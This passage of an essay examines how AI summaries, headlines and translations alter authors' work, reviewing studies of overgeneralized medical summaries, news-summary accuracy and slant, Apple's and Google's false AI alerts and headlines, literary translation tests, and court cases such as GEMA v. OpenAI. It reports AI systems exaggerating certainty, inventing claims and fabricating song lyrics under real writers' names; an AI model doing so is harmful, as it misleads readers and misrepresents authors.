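Two coders checked the sources and summaries for three kinds of broad conclusion, and a text with any of them counted as generalized. The first was a generic, which describes a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second was a result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds now and not only in the sample, and the third was a recommendation to act. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the source had made the broader claim, not whether the claim was true.

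One abstract concluded that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and a doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to look for them.

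The table shows the share of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that had a generalized conclusion. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had one. The researchers also tested some models with a prompt that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies".

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
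| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Asking for accuracy made every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse at preserving the scope of a paper's conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they haven't tested that explanation. The instruction also didn't mention scope.

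Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company. The paper recommends Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. That recommendation is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but a test on 100 abstracts can easily miss a real effect.

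The researchers also compared the AI summaries of full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize new studies for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. LLaMA 3.3's rate of generalized conclusions, 89%, was about four and a half times the abstracts' 20%, yet the odds ratio was 39. Press officers, who have reasons to hype a study, might also have generalized more than experts writing for colleagues.

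The bigger problem is that, for the four older models, the number of summaries scored as introducing a generalized conclusion is exactly the number that switched from past to present tense, under every prompt. Generics are in the present tense by definition, so a summary can't introduce one into a past-tense conclusion without also changing the tense. But some tense changes are nearly harmless, such as the paper's example of a summary saying that surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers instead of "was associated." The separate count of generics is still worrying, because GPT-4 Turbo replaced a narrower claim with a generic in 51 of 200 summaries.

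These models are all old now, but Belem and colleagues tested newer ones on a related problem, whether a rewrite keeps the certainty of a finding. When asked to rewrite a single scientific finding in newspaper style, GPT-5.4 changed its certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. By the same measure, human-written news versions changed it in 24%, though the journalists had more context and different goals. Gemini made findings more certain far more often than less certain, while GPT-5.4 did the opposite, so the newer models don't all exaggerate.

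Belem and colleagues also had five cheaper models summarize, paraphrase or simplify whole abstracts. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched with the source, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers call this initial evidence.

Unlike the general request for accuracy, instructions that named the problem helped somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty of the original, which together cut the share of distorted news rewrites from 64% to 42%, averaged over the five cheaper models. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That is an improvement for someone who reads hundreds of summaries, but it does little for a scientist whose one finding is misreported.

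The two papers differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting it to zero, because the odds of generalized conclusions were 76% lower there than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at zero. The two studies tested different models and measured different errors, so neither result supports general advice.

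Why models do this is unclear. Both papers suggest that training on human ratings may reward confident answers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) also suggests that developers may unintentionally teach models to overrate scientific claims when they try to reduce misinformation by training them to trust scientific sources.

### News questions and news articles

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public media organizations in 18 countries assessed responses from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and found significant problems in 45% of them. According to Library Learning Space, 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems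 in 76% of its responses, largely because of poor sourcing.

The study tested answers to questions about the news, not summaries of a given article. An assistant answering a question must first find and choose sources, so it can fail before it summarizes anything. An answer based on an outdated page doesn't show how well the assistant would summarize the right one. Even specialists confuse the two tasks. Peters and Chin-Yee cite the first round of this research, which the BBC published in February 2025, as a test of "news summarization".

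The October study found some improvement over that first round. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July.

The best evidence on summaries of a given article comes from Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They used the built-in summary functions of three browsers to summarize 13,777 political news articles from 15 American outlets. A model then checked each summary sentence against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted. Microsoft Edge did best, with 88.3%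 supported, and Google Chrome worst, with 76.6%.

This is much better than people might expect from the EBU's figures. Xia and colleagues read 90 of the summaries closely and found that most errors were imprecise wording or added background, and that the background was usually true. They estimate that less than 1% of all sentences were outright inventions. Still, adding background that a reporter left out on purpose changes her article even if the background is correct, because readers will assume she included it.

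The accuracy score is also a kind of precision, so the misleading two-sentence summary of the Hillside column would score 100%.

### An opinion writer's stance

Xia and colleagues also measured political slant and emotion in the articles and their summaries. About 31% of articles with an ideological slant received a less slanted summary, while neutral articles almost always received neutral ones. Anger decreased most, with 56% of angry articles receiving a calmer summary, and 73% in Edge. Most summaries of articles with a personal tone lost that tone.

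The researchers see benefits for readers, since angry and partisan news puts many people off politics. But they acknowledge that the summaries reflect less closely what journalists and publishers intended. How much this matters depends on the article. A reporter who let some irritation slip into a budget story may be glad if a summary removes it. But if a columnist is furious about a prison death and wants readers to be too, her anger is part of what Hancher called active intention, and a calm summary makes her seem to care less than she does.

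However, these figures can't quite show whether a summary keeps a columnist's position. Suppose a column angrily attacks the governor and the summary reads, "The columnist argues that the governor should resign." The summary is neutral in tone, but it still tells readers what she thinks. A summary that mentioned only the governor's budget would also be neutral, but it would leave out her view. A measure of the summary's tone could treat the two alike. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask readers what position the writer holds, as Röttger and colleagues did for edited paragraphs.

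The summaries also toned down some views more often than others. They moderated 41% of the articles that favored Republicans but 23% of those that criticized them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suspect that the writers expressed these views in different ways, which would make some easier to remove. Whatever the cause, a writer has reason to complain if her praise is removed more often than her opponent's criticism.

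Merging several articles into one summary distorts them differently. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles and measured the political leanings in the combined summary. Centrist views should have made up about a third of it, but their share ranged from 4% to 22%, depending on the model. So a chatbot that combines a moderate writer's article with others may leave out nearly all of her views, even if a browser's summary of her article alone represents them fairly well.

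### Fiction

A summary normally starts with the most important fact, which a novelist may have hidden until the end. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), the village doctor who narrates the investigation turns out to be the murderer. "Dr. Sheppard murders Ackroyd and then helps Poirot investigate" is accurate and covers the main event, but it spoils the book for anyone who hasn't read it. "A village doctor describes how Poirot investigates a murder" omits the most important fact in the plot, but is closer to what Christie wanted a new reader to know. The first summary is the useful one for a student revising for an exam. Which summary is faithful depends on who is asking and whether they have read the book, so the system needs that information to choose between them.

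Ambiguity is easier to keep because it takes only a few words to convey. A summary of *The Turn of the Screw* can refer to "ghosts that may or may not be real" and leave the question open, as Henry James did. But a summarizer may replace a doubtful ending with a definite one because the definite one is easier to state. This may have happened in Subbiah and colleagues' study, where a summary turned a contemplative ending into a contented one.

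There is little evidence on summaries of whole novels. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a 2024 study, *FABLES*, which found that Claude models summarized books more faithfully than GPT models did. But a summary can get the events of a plot right without preserving the order in which readers learn about them, and both Ackroyd summaries would pass a fact check.

### Headlines and alerts

Platforms produce the shortest summaries, often placing them where readers expect the publisher's own words. Apple introduced AI summaries of iPhone notifications in October 2024. The feature combines several notifications from one app into a single sentence, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). One summary, shown under the BBC's name, falsely said that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. The BBC's story was about the charge that he had murdered the chief executive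 of UnitedHealthcare. Another summary falsely said that police had arrested Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu (SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*).

The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics, as The A.V. Club's *Apple Intelligence will stop summarizing news notifications (for now)* reported. The news summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26. Apple gave them a distinct look and, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*, said it had improved their quality. Reports on the test version differ on whether Apple would ask users first. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* said the summaries would come on automatically, while Gotechtor described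 a screen asking users which kinds of app to include.

The new look shows that a machine wrote the alert, but not what the publisher wrote. It also doesn't fix the underlying weakness. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* points out that Apple's system works only from the notifications, which are already very short, and can't open the articles to find out what they mean. After the feature came back, it condensed five items from Apple's own news app into "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". heise notes that all the parts are true but make little sense together.

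In 2025, Google tested AI headlines of about four words in Discover, its news feed, and some misrepresented the articles. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect Valve's new Steam Machine to cost as little as a games console. The Decoder reports that Google headlined the article "Steam Machine price revealed", though it gave no price. Android Authority found "Qi2 slows down older Pixels" above an article that only advised against paying extra for a faster charger. Google called the test a small experiment, but in January 2026 it confirmed that the headlines were a permanent feature, saying they were good for "user satisfaction".

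Google later said it has no plans to roll out AI headlines in Search, but Columbia Journalism Review reports that the company expects to run similar experiments there.

Google says the Discover headlines don't replace any publisher's title. Android Authority explains that they label "trending topics" that several outlets have covered. That might describe the system fairly, but a reader sees one headline above one outlet's story and will naturally connect the two. A reader who expects a price because of the headline and finds none in the article is likely to blame Ars Technica.

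### Whether readers go on to the original

Defenders of AI summaries can reply that everyone knows a summary is partial, and that readers who care will open the original. Some do, and a good summary can also bring an author readers who would otherwise never have found her.

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Xia and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center report that Google users are less likely to click on a link when an AI summary appears in the results. The original is easier to reach from a summary in a browser, since the person who asks for it already has the article open, but people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the article.

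Knowing that a summary is partial protects readers from only some errors. They can guess that a 40-page study contains more detail than the paragraph they have read, but not that the missing detail is a 26-week limit or that the author was joking. Brevity also doesn't excuse what a summary adds, such as a false alert under the BBC's name.

The reply works best for summaries that leave readers curious, such as a blurb that doesn't name the murderer, and badly for summaries that seem complete. Someone who has read that Hillside's phone ban made pupils calmer and more enterprising has no reason to look up the column, so they won't learn that its author had a complaint.

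## AI translation and loyalty to the author

A reader who distrusts a summary can check the original, but most readers of a translated novel can't read the original. They depend on a translator, who can't be faithful to the author by leaving the wording alone. Translators have long disagreed about what they should preserve instead.

### What a translator owes the author

In his Berlin lecture of June 1813, *On the Different Methods of Translating*, the German philosopher Friedrich Schleiermacher described the translator's basic choice. The translator can move the reader toward the author, so that the work still feels foreign, or move the author toward the reader, so that he seems to have written in the reader's language. Many later theories echo this choice, as Pym (1995) notes in *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge*.

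Schleiermacher wanted translators to move the reader toward the author. He argued that people's thoughts take shape in their own language, so nobody can know what the Roman historian Tacitus would have written if he had grown up German. He admitted that translators who follow this approach have to bend their own language toward the foreign one and may look inept, and that comedy suffers badly because it depends on natural speech. Someone who asks a chatbot for a translation that "reads as if it were written in English" is asking it to move the author toward the reader, perhaps without realizing there was a choice.

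The French translator Antoine Berman, who worked mainly on Latin American fiction, described how translators damage novels without meaning to. His *La traduction comme épreuve de l'étranger* (1985) lists twelve "deforming tendencies". Among other things, translators clarify what the author left vague, lengthen the text, make plain prose more elegant, and flatten rhythm and dialect. The result is usually smoother than the original, so few readers notice. For example, the Argentine novelist Roberto Arlt used three different Spanish words for "face", and a translator who uses only one makes his vocabulary poorer. The French translation of one Faulkner passage has 22 punctuation marks, while the original has four.

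A two-word sentence from Gustave Flaubert's *Sentimental Education* (1869) is enough to show three of these tendencies. The hero, Frédéric, has lost the woman he loves and seen a friend killed. The next chapter begins *Il voyagea*, "He traveled." A deliberately bad translation might read:

> Seeking to forget all he had lost, he journeyed through distant lands.

The first seven words are clarification, because they supply a motive that Flaubert doesn't give. "Journeyed" and "distant lands" ennoble a plain verb. The sentence has also expanded from two words to twelve, so it is no longer abrupt. Yet nothing in it contradicts the novel, which goes on to mention steamships, tents and ruins. A program that checked the translation's claims against the novel might well approve it.

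Berman also opposed replacing a foreign idiom with a local one. He defended André Gide's nearly literal French version of "He did not care a tinker's curse", from Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, because a novel full of French equivalents would have Conrad's sailors thinking in French images. By that standard, translating "I wouldn't bet my house on it" with the French idiom about putting one's hand in the fire distorts the original. The change does little harm in a short article about nurses, but Berman was thinking of novels, where a translator makes thousands of such choices.

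Christiane Nord, a German translation scholar, builds on her colleague Hans Vermeer's proposal that a translation's purpose should determine its method. Critics objected that this would turn translators into mercenaries. In *Function plus Loyalty*, Nord (2007) answers that translators also owe loyalty to the author, the client and the readers. In her view, they may change a good deal to make a text work for new readers, but they must not reverse the author's intentions, and they must tell readers if they depart from what readers expect of a translation.

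Nord distinguishes loyalty to people from fidelity to words. Translators of St. Paul's letters have traditionally used a single word for the Greek *porneia*, "fornication" in English and *Unzucht* in German. This is consistent, but *Unzucht* is an obsolete legal term for practices that most readers are sure they avoid. Paul wanted people to change how they lived, and these readers conclude that they don't need to. In their 1999 New Testament, Nord and her husband, the theologian Klaus Berger, chose different words, including "sex scandal", for different passages. They explained their method in the preface, but some reviewers were appalled.

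Another of Nord and Berger's decisions concerns a line in the Gospel of John, which can mean either that the darkness did not understand the light or that it did not overcome it. They chose the second meaning because they thought ordinary readers couldn't decide for themselves. Berman would probably have objected to this as clarification. It would be disloyal to an author who wanted the ambiguity, as Henry James presumably did with his ghosts. A translator can follow Nord's rule only after finding out whether an ambiguity is deliberate.

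Nord's account of loyalty is the most useful for judging AI translation because it allows large changes of wording but protects what the author meant. She defines loyalty as a moral principle for relationships between human beings, so a model can't owe it to anyone, and the duty falls on the people who order and publish the translation.

### *The Joke* in English

Milan Kundera's first novel, *The Joke* (1967), is about Ludvik, a Czech student whose flippant postcard to a girlfriend gets him expelled from the Communist Party and sent to hard labor. Four characters narrate it. The British publisher cut and rearranged the book in 1969. According to a 1970 review in The New York Review of Books, the changes included dropping a chapter on Moravian folk music and moving the narrative of Helena, who still loves the Party, from near the beginning to later in the book. Kundera had introduced a sincere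 believer before dwelling on the Party's victim. The new order brought readers to Ludvik's sufferings sooner, which made the book more like the anti-communist novel that Western readers expected. Even a perfect translation of every remaining sentence would not have restored the missing chapter or Kundera's order.

Kundera protested in the *Times Literary Supplement*. He granted that the publisher had wanted to improve sales, but compared its contempt for art to that of officials in Moscow who had altered one of his plays. The American edition put Helena back but still left out the music chapter. *Dissent* later wrote that the American publisher had reprinted the British version, but the 1970 reviewer quotes differences between the two. Kuhiwczak (1990) writes in *Translation as appropriation* that English-speaking critics had seen no reason to complain about the first translations, although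 these were condensed and normalized.

Penguin published a partly restored text of Kundera's *The Joke*, and in 1982 Michael Henry Heim produced a new translation, which Kundera at first endorsed. He later rejected it as a "translation-adaptation" to the taste of the time, the country and the translator, in a preface quoted by Kirkus Reviews' 1992 notice of the novel. The reviewer called this a literary tantrum. Kundera had written word-for-word corrections onto enlarged photocopies of Heim's translation, which led to a fifth English version, published in 1992 as the definitive one.

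The American scholar Allison Stanger then compared the 1992 text with the 1967 Czech text. Stanger's *In Search of The Joke*, an open letter to Kundera, reports that more than fifty passages were missing. Some were about folk music and came from the same part of the book that was damaged in 1969. Others showed Czechs who had welcomed the Red Army and hoped for a new Slavic era. In the preface, Kundera criticized other people's changes but didn't mention these omissions.

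Kundera had the right to revise his novel, and by Van Camp's principles his own cuts are less objectionable than the publisher's. But he didn't tell readers about his cuts, and a reader who trusted the word "definitive" would have thought this edition was the book Czechs read in 1967. According to the Dublin Review of Books, readers of his revised Czech editions have had similar trouble finding passages they remember. Anyone who translates *The Joke* now, with or without AI, has to decide which version to be loyal to.

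### How AI translations compare with published ones

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test with ordinary readers. It used 15 recent novels, five each in French, Polish and Japanese, whose English translations came out in 2025 or 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen those translations in training. Two AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also translated each novel's opening into English. They wrote guidelines for the book, translated the opening in pieces, reviewed each piece for faithfulness and style, and revised the whole.

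Fifteen keen readers of fiction each read about 8,000 words of two novels in both versions, without knowing which was which. At least a day later, they compared the same text in passages of about 300 words and highlighted good and poor wording.

| | Human translation | AI translation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, whole excerpt | 19 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Preferred, short passages | 522 of 772 | 250 of 772 |
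| Fairly or very willing to read on | 66% | 54% |
| Words marked good, per 1,000 | 108 | 69 |
| Words marked poor, per 1,000 | 43 | 101 |

Readers' preference for the human versions of whole excerpts could be due to chance, but their preference in the short passages is clear. Preferences also varied widely by book. Readers chose the AI version in only 4% of the passages from one novel but in 88% of those from another, *Hooked*, so hiring a professional translator doesn't guarantee that readers will prefer the result. Readers couldn't reliably tell which version was AI (they were right in 17 of 30 comparisons), and in 28 of 30 they believed the one they preferred was human.

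These readers judged the English without seeing the source texts, so they could have praised a graceful sentence that reversed the author's meaning. Their complaints about the AI versions mostly concerned style, especially awkward sentence structure, which came up in half of the readings. Some also concerned meaning, as when a reader couldn't tell who was speaking.

Only people who know both languages can reliably find errors of meaning. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) draws on more than a million words of literary translation by four models, in seven language directions, in which professional translation firms marked errors by type. When the models revised their own drafts, fluency, style and terminology improved most reliably. Gains in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. Revision could therefore leave a mistranslation in place and make it harder to spot, because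 the sentence around it reads well.

AI translation may be worse in languages other than English. Ferstler and colleagues had two novels translated into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, and five native speakers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages. In Polish, the AI version replaced the ordinary word for "obituary" with a phrase meaning "posthumous press articles". However, one reader wrongly criticized *librerías de viejo* (second-hand bookshops) as unidiomatic in every variety of Spanish, though it is a standard term in Spain and Mexico. Two books and five readers are too few for firm conclusions, but *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) reports a similar result from a 2025 comparison, in which no prompt brought ChatGPT's creative translations close to human work in most of the languages studied.

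Contrary to the readers' judgments, every automatic measure that Ferstler and colleagues tried favored the AI translations, including one that used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) explains that researchers use model judges because bilingual people with literary expertise are scarce and expensive. It checked four model judges against one another, not against people, and found moderate agreement.

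### Whether models show Berman's tendencies

Berman's list describes human translators, and in some respects it fits them better than it fits models. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared translations across 54 languages and found that models translate more literally than people, although recent models have narrowed the gap considerably. A literal translator has less occasion to clarify. In Ferstler's test, the AI excerpts were also less than 1% longer on average than the human ones, so there is no sign that the models expanded the novels more than professionals did. (Both may have expanded them, since word counts in French, Polish and Japanese can't be compared directly with English.)

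A literal translation doesn't always preserve what Berman cared about. In the opening of Wiesław Myśliwski's novel *Needle's Eye*, the AI version has a man whose "legs refuse obedience", while in the human version they won't do what they're told. The phrase is a common Polish idiom for legs that give way, which the model presumably translated word for word. A Polish reader would hardly notice it, but an English reader may think Myśliwski coined it. The AI version of a Marc Levy novel similarly kept the Latin *manu militari*, which French newspapers routinely use for "by force". In English it sounds learned, so the literal translation ennobled the sentence. Schleiermacher warned against this kind of literalness when he distinguished a skilled foreign-sounding translation from a schoolboy's.

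Damage to rhythm is more plausible. Readers described the AI prose as choppy or complained of run-on sentences, though nobody compared its rhythm with the original's. Older evidence suggests that vocabulary also shrinks. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) links this loss to Berman's tendencies and cites a 2015 comparison in which human translations had less varied vocabulary than their sources, and machine translations had the least varied. Those systems are now obsolete. Ferstler's readers found the human versions more varied or expressive in 18 comparisons and the AI versions in 10, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these tests measured dialect, which Berman considered essential to great prose.

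Revision may bring the tendencies back. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis* had models revise their own translations repeatedly, and each version was less literal than the last. Human translators also move away from literal drafts, often for good reasons, but a publisher who keeps asking a model for more polish pushes the text toward the smoothness Berman objected to.

The choice Schleiermacher described also appears in large collections of translations. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, scored 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. Paragraphs that more closely resembled prose originally written in English tended to score lower for faithfulness. This pattern held for human translators and Google Translate but was weaker for TranslateGemma, a newer model. The faithfulness scores came from COMET-KIWI,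 one of the programs whose ratings differed from those of Ferstler's readers. Those readers weren't judging faithfulness, so the difference doesn't show that the faithfulness scores are wrong, but COMET-KIWI may partly reward literal wording.

### Publishers and Kindle Translate

Publishers are already selling AI-assisted translations. Ferstler and colleagues mention Veen Bosch & Keuning, the largest Dutch trade publisher, and Japan's Shogakukan, which released an app with AI-assisted translations of light novels for American and Canadian readers.

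Amazon started Kindle Translate, a test service for self-published authors, in November 2025. Amazon (2025) says that the service now translates between English and five other languages (Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese) and that thousands of authors use it. Amazon labels the translations and says that customers give them more than four stars on average. Like Ferstler's readers, those customers can mostly judge only how the book reads in their own language.

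Authors can preview a translation before publishing it, but they don't have to. According to Amazon's help page, they can also choose to have a book translated and published automatically in new languages as the service adds them. Amazon checks every translation for accuracy before publication, and a spokeswoman told Slator that AI does the checking, using a method developed with language specialists (*Kindle Translate How Amazon Wants to Create AI-Translated eBooks in 72 Hours*). Amazon's checker may be better than the measures Ferstler tested, but those measures favored AI translations, which is a reason to have human readers check them as well.

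A preview is little use to an author who can't read it. Kundera could correct his French proofs heavily, as photographs on Knihovny.cz show, because he knew French. An author who knows no Portuguese might ask a second AI system to translate the book back into English. This would probably expose a missing chapter or a reversed claim, but it can also hide a problem. All five of Amazon's other languages have familiar and formal words for "you". If two characters in an English novel become lovers, the translator has to decide when they switch. A translation that has them still using the formal word at breakfast comes back into English as the same "you" throughout, and the author sees nothing wrong. (Some of the passages Kundera cut from the 1992 English version, but kept in French, were about just this distinction.)

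For a better check, the author could list the things she most wants to keep, such as a running joke, a deliberate ambiguity or the moment when two people become intimate. She could then pay a native speaker who also reads English to check those passages and a few random pages. This costs far less than a full translation. It can't guarantee the quality of the rest of the book, but if several of the sampled pages are bad, she knows not to publish the translation.

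### If the alternative is no translation

Fewer than 5% of the titles on Amazon's American site exist in more than one language, according to company figures reported by PPC Land. No publisher is likely to pay a translator for a self-published novel with 900 readers, so the realistic choice is between an AI translation and none. After more than half of the AI readings in Ferstler's test, people were fairly or very willing to read on. A reader who would otherwise have no translation gains a lot from one like that, and so does the author.

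The argument is much weaker for a novel that a publisher would otherwise have paid someone to translate. It also doesn't account for the harm a poor translation can do to an author. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) acknowledges that machine translation can bring a work to more people sooner, but also that a poor translation can affect how those readers see the author. An Italian publisher might also be less willing to commission a good translation if a cheap one is already on sale.

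Readers should know when a translation was made by AI, even if nobody would have paid for a human one. The readers in Ferstler's study tended to prefer text they believed was human but couldn't tell which text was, so sellers have a motive not to mention AI. A label also helps the author, because readers who know that software translated the book may blame the software for a clumsy sentence. The label would be more useful if it also showed whether someone who knows both languages had checked the text.

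## Who can object when AI alters a published work

An author who dislikes an AI translation of her novel has usually agreed to it. She has a harder problem when someone alters her published work without asking. Few such disputes have reached a court, and judges have mostly decided them without ruling on whether the changes distorted the work.

### The new ending of *Raanjhanaa*

The hero dies in the Hindi film *Raanjhanaa* (2013), but in August 2025 the studio, Eros International, re-released it in Tamil with an AI-generated ending in which he survives. The director, Aanand L. Rai, called this "artistic vandalism", according to *Raanjhanaa on the Big Screen (Again)* (2025), an article on the Indian law blog SpicyIP. Eros replied that it owned the copyright and that existing contracts waived moral rights.

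Rai's main difficulty is that Indian law doesn't count him as the film's author. The author is the producer, meaning whoever takes the initiative and responsibility for making the film, and only an author can invoke the right of integrity. Courts have applied this rule to other directors. In 2013 Ramesh Sippy failed to stop a 3D version of his film *Sholay* because the Bombay High Court held that the contracts decided who held which rights. In 2015 a Delhi judge acknowledged a director's creative contribution but said the court couldn't grant moral rights that the statute didn't provide.

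The alleged waiver therefore matters less than it seemed from the publicity. If Rai isn't the author, he had no moral rights to waive, and striking down the waiver wouldn't give him any.

SpicyIP adds that Rai would struggle even if he were the author, because he complained that the story was changed, not that his reputation was damaged. That is a fair reading of Indian law since 1994. The article also cites Roland Barthes to argue that no one owns a film's meaning. This is less convincing here, because Rai filmed the hero's death, however viewers interpret it.

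The screenwriter, Himanshu Sharma, may be better placed to object than the director. A screenplay is a literary work, and its author is the person who wrote it, so he could argue that the new ending distorts his script. He would still have to show harm to his honor or reputation, and Eros would presumably point to his contract.

No court appears to have ruled on the new ending. In July 2026 the Madras High Court refused to stop the release of an AI-enhanced version of another film, *Kochadaiiyaan*. The applicant was an advertising company in a long financial dispute with the producer, and the case wasn't about integrity (Thyagarajan, 2026, *Madras High Court refuses to restrain release of AI-enhanced version*).

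### Altered lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a particular song were. The answers mixed real lyrics with invented ones. For Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", ChatGPT gave the first four lines correctly and made up others.

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in answers. The answers infringed even though they included invented lines, because the original parts were still recognizable. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose its revenue from the lyrics and to pay damages.

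GEMA had also asked the court to stop OpenAI from attributing the altered lyrics to the songwriters. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that this was the only part of the case GEMA lost. The judges explain why at the end of their decision, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025).

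For two of the songs, ChatGPT had credited the band that performed them, so it hadn't attributed the altered words to the writers. For the others, GEMA relied on the general right of personality. German courts have used this right to protect artists when someone passes off a stranger's work as the artist's own, as in a case about forged watercolors signed with the name of the painter Emil Nolde. The Munich judges held that the altered lyrics were different because they were still adaptations of the writers' own songs. They also declined to extend the right, because a songwriting credit affects someone's professional life, where German law intervenes only against serious consequences such as stigmatization or social exclusion.

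As a fallback, GEMA invoked a copyright provision on authors' credits. The judges saw no need to apply it, since they had already banned the altered lyrics, with or without an author's name attached. For the same reason, they left open whether the lyrics were distortions under section 14, the German right of integrity.

The songwriters therefore got the altered lyrics banned without the court needing to decide whether the alterations wronged them. The judges noted that a separate order about names is useful when an author has to tolerate an altered version, for instance because of a license. If OpenAI got a license for the lyrics and ChatGPT kept inventing verses, Grönemeyer might have to rely on the claims the court left undecided.

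A songwriter might have a better personality claim if ChatGPT invented a whole song and credited him with it than if it added a false verse to one of his real songs. Nothing in the invented song would be his, so the case would resemble the Nolde forgeries. The real song with a false verse is probably more likely to fool his fans, but under the Munich reasoning it doesn't count as someone else's work.

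The judgment isn't final. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, according to the music-news report *KI-Urteil* (2026).

### Why a worse summary can be safer

American authors and publishers have had some early success in challenging AI summaries for being too similar to the originals, rather than for being inaccurate. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a claim by novelists including George R. R. Martin in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*. He thought a jury could find ChatGPT's detailed summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel, because it reproduced the plot, characters and themes. In November, Judge Colleen McMahon let a group of news publishers pursue a similar claim over summaries of their articles in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether the summaries were fair use, the American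 exception for some unlicensed copying.

To win, a copyright owner must show that the summary took protected expression, which includes a novel's detailed plot but not the facts in a news story. If the defendant claims fair use, judges look closely at whether the copy could replace the original in the market. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's comparison of AI cases, reports that a California judge called this the most important factor in *Kadrey v. Meta*. In a 1994 case about a parody, the Supreme Court said that copyright law offers a remedy for sales lost to a substitute, but not for sales lost to mockery or a scathing review. By the same logic, an author has no copyright complaint merely because a misleading summary puts people off her book.

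Accuracy can even make the company more likely to infringe. In Martin's novel, Ned Stark confesses to treason and the young king has him beheaded anyway. A summary in which the king pardons him would still infringe if it copied the rest of the plot. But if the chatbot also got the murders, marriages and battles wrong, its summary would soon resemble the novel too little to infringe Martin's copyright, although readers would still think they were learning what he wrote.

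The gap is wider for journalism because copyright does not protect facts. The bad summary of the Hillside column presented the columnist's joke about enterprise education as sincere praise, but it would probably be lawful because it copied almost none of her wording. A long, faithful retelling that kept her jokes in order would be legally riskier for the company.

This doesn't make distortion a general defense. A chatbot that copies an article and changes only "may cause" to "causes" has still copied the article. In such cases, copyright protects the author's meaning by accident, as it did for the German songwriters.

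One claim in the Cohere case concerns misattribution. The publishers said that Cohere's chatbot had invented articles and presented them under the publishers' names, and Judge McMahon let them pursue this claim under trademark law. Such a claim is much more useful to a newspaper with a famous brand than to a freelance reporter.

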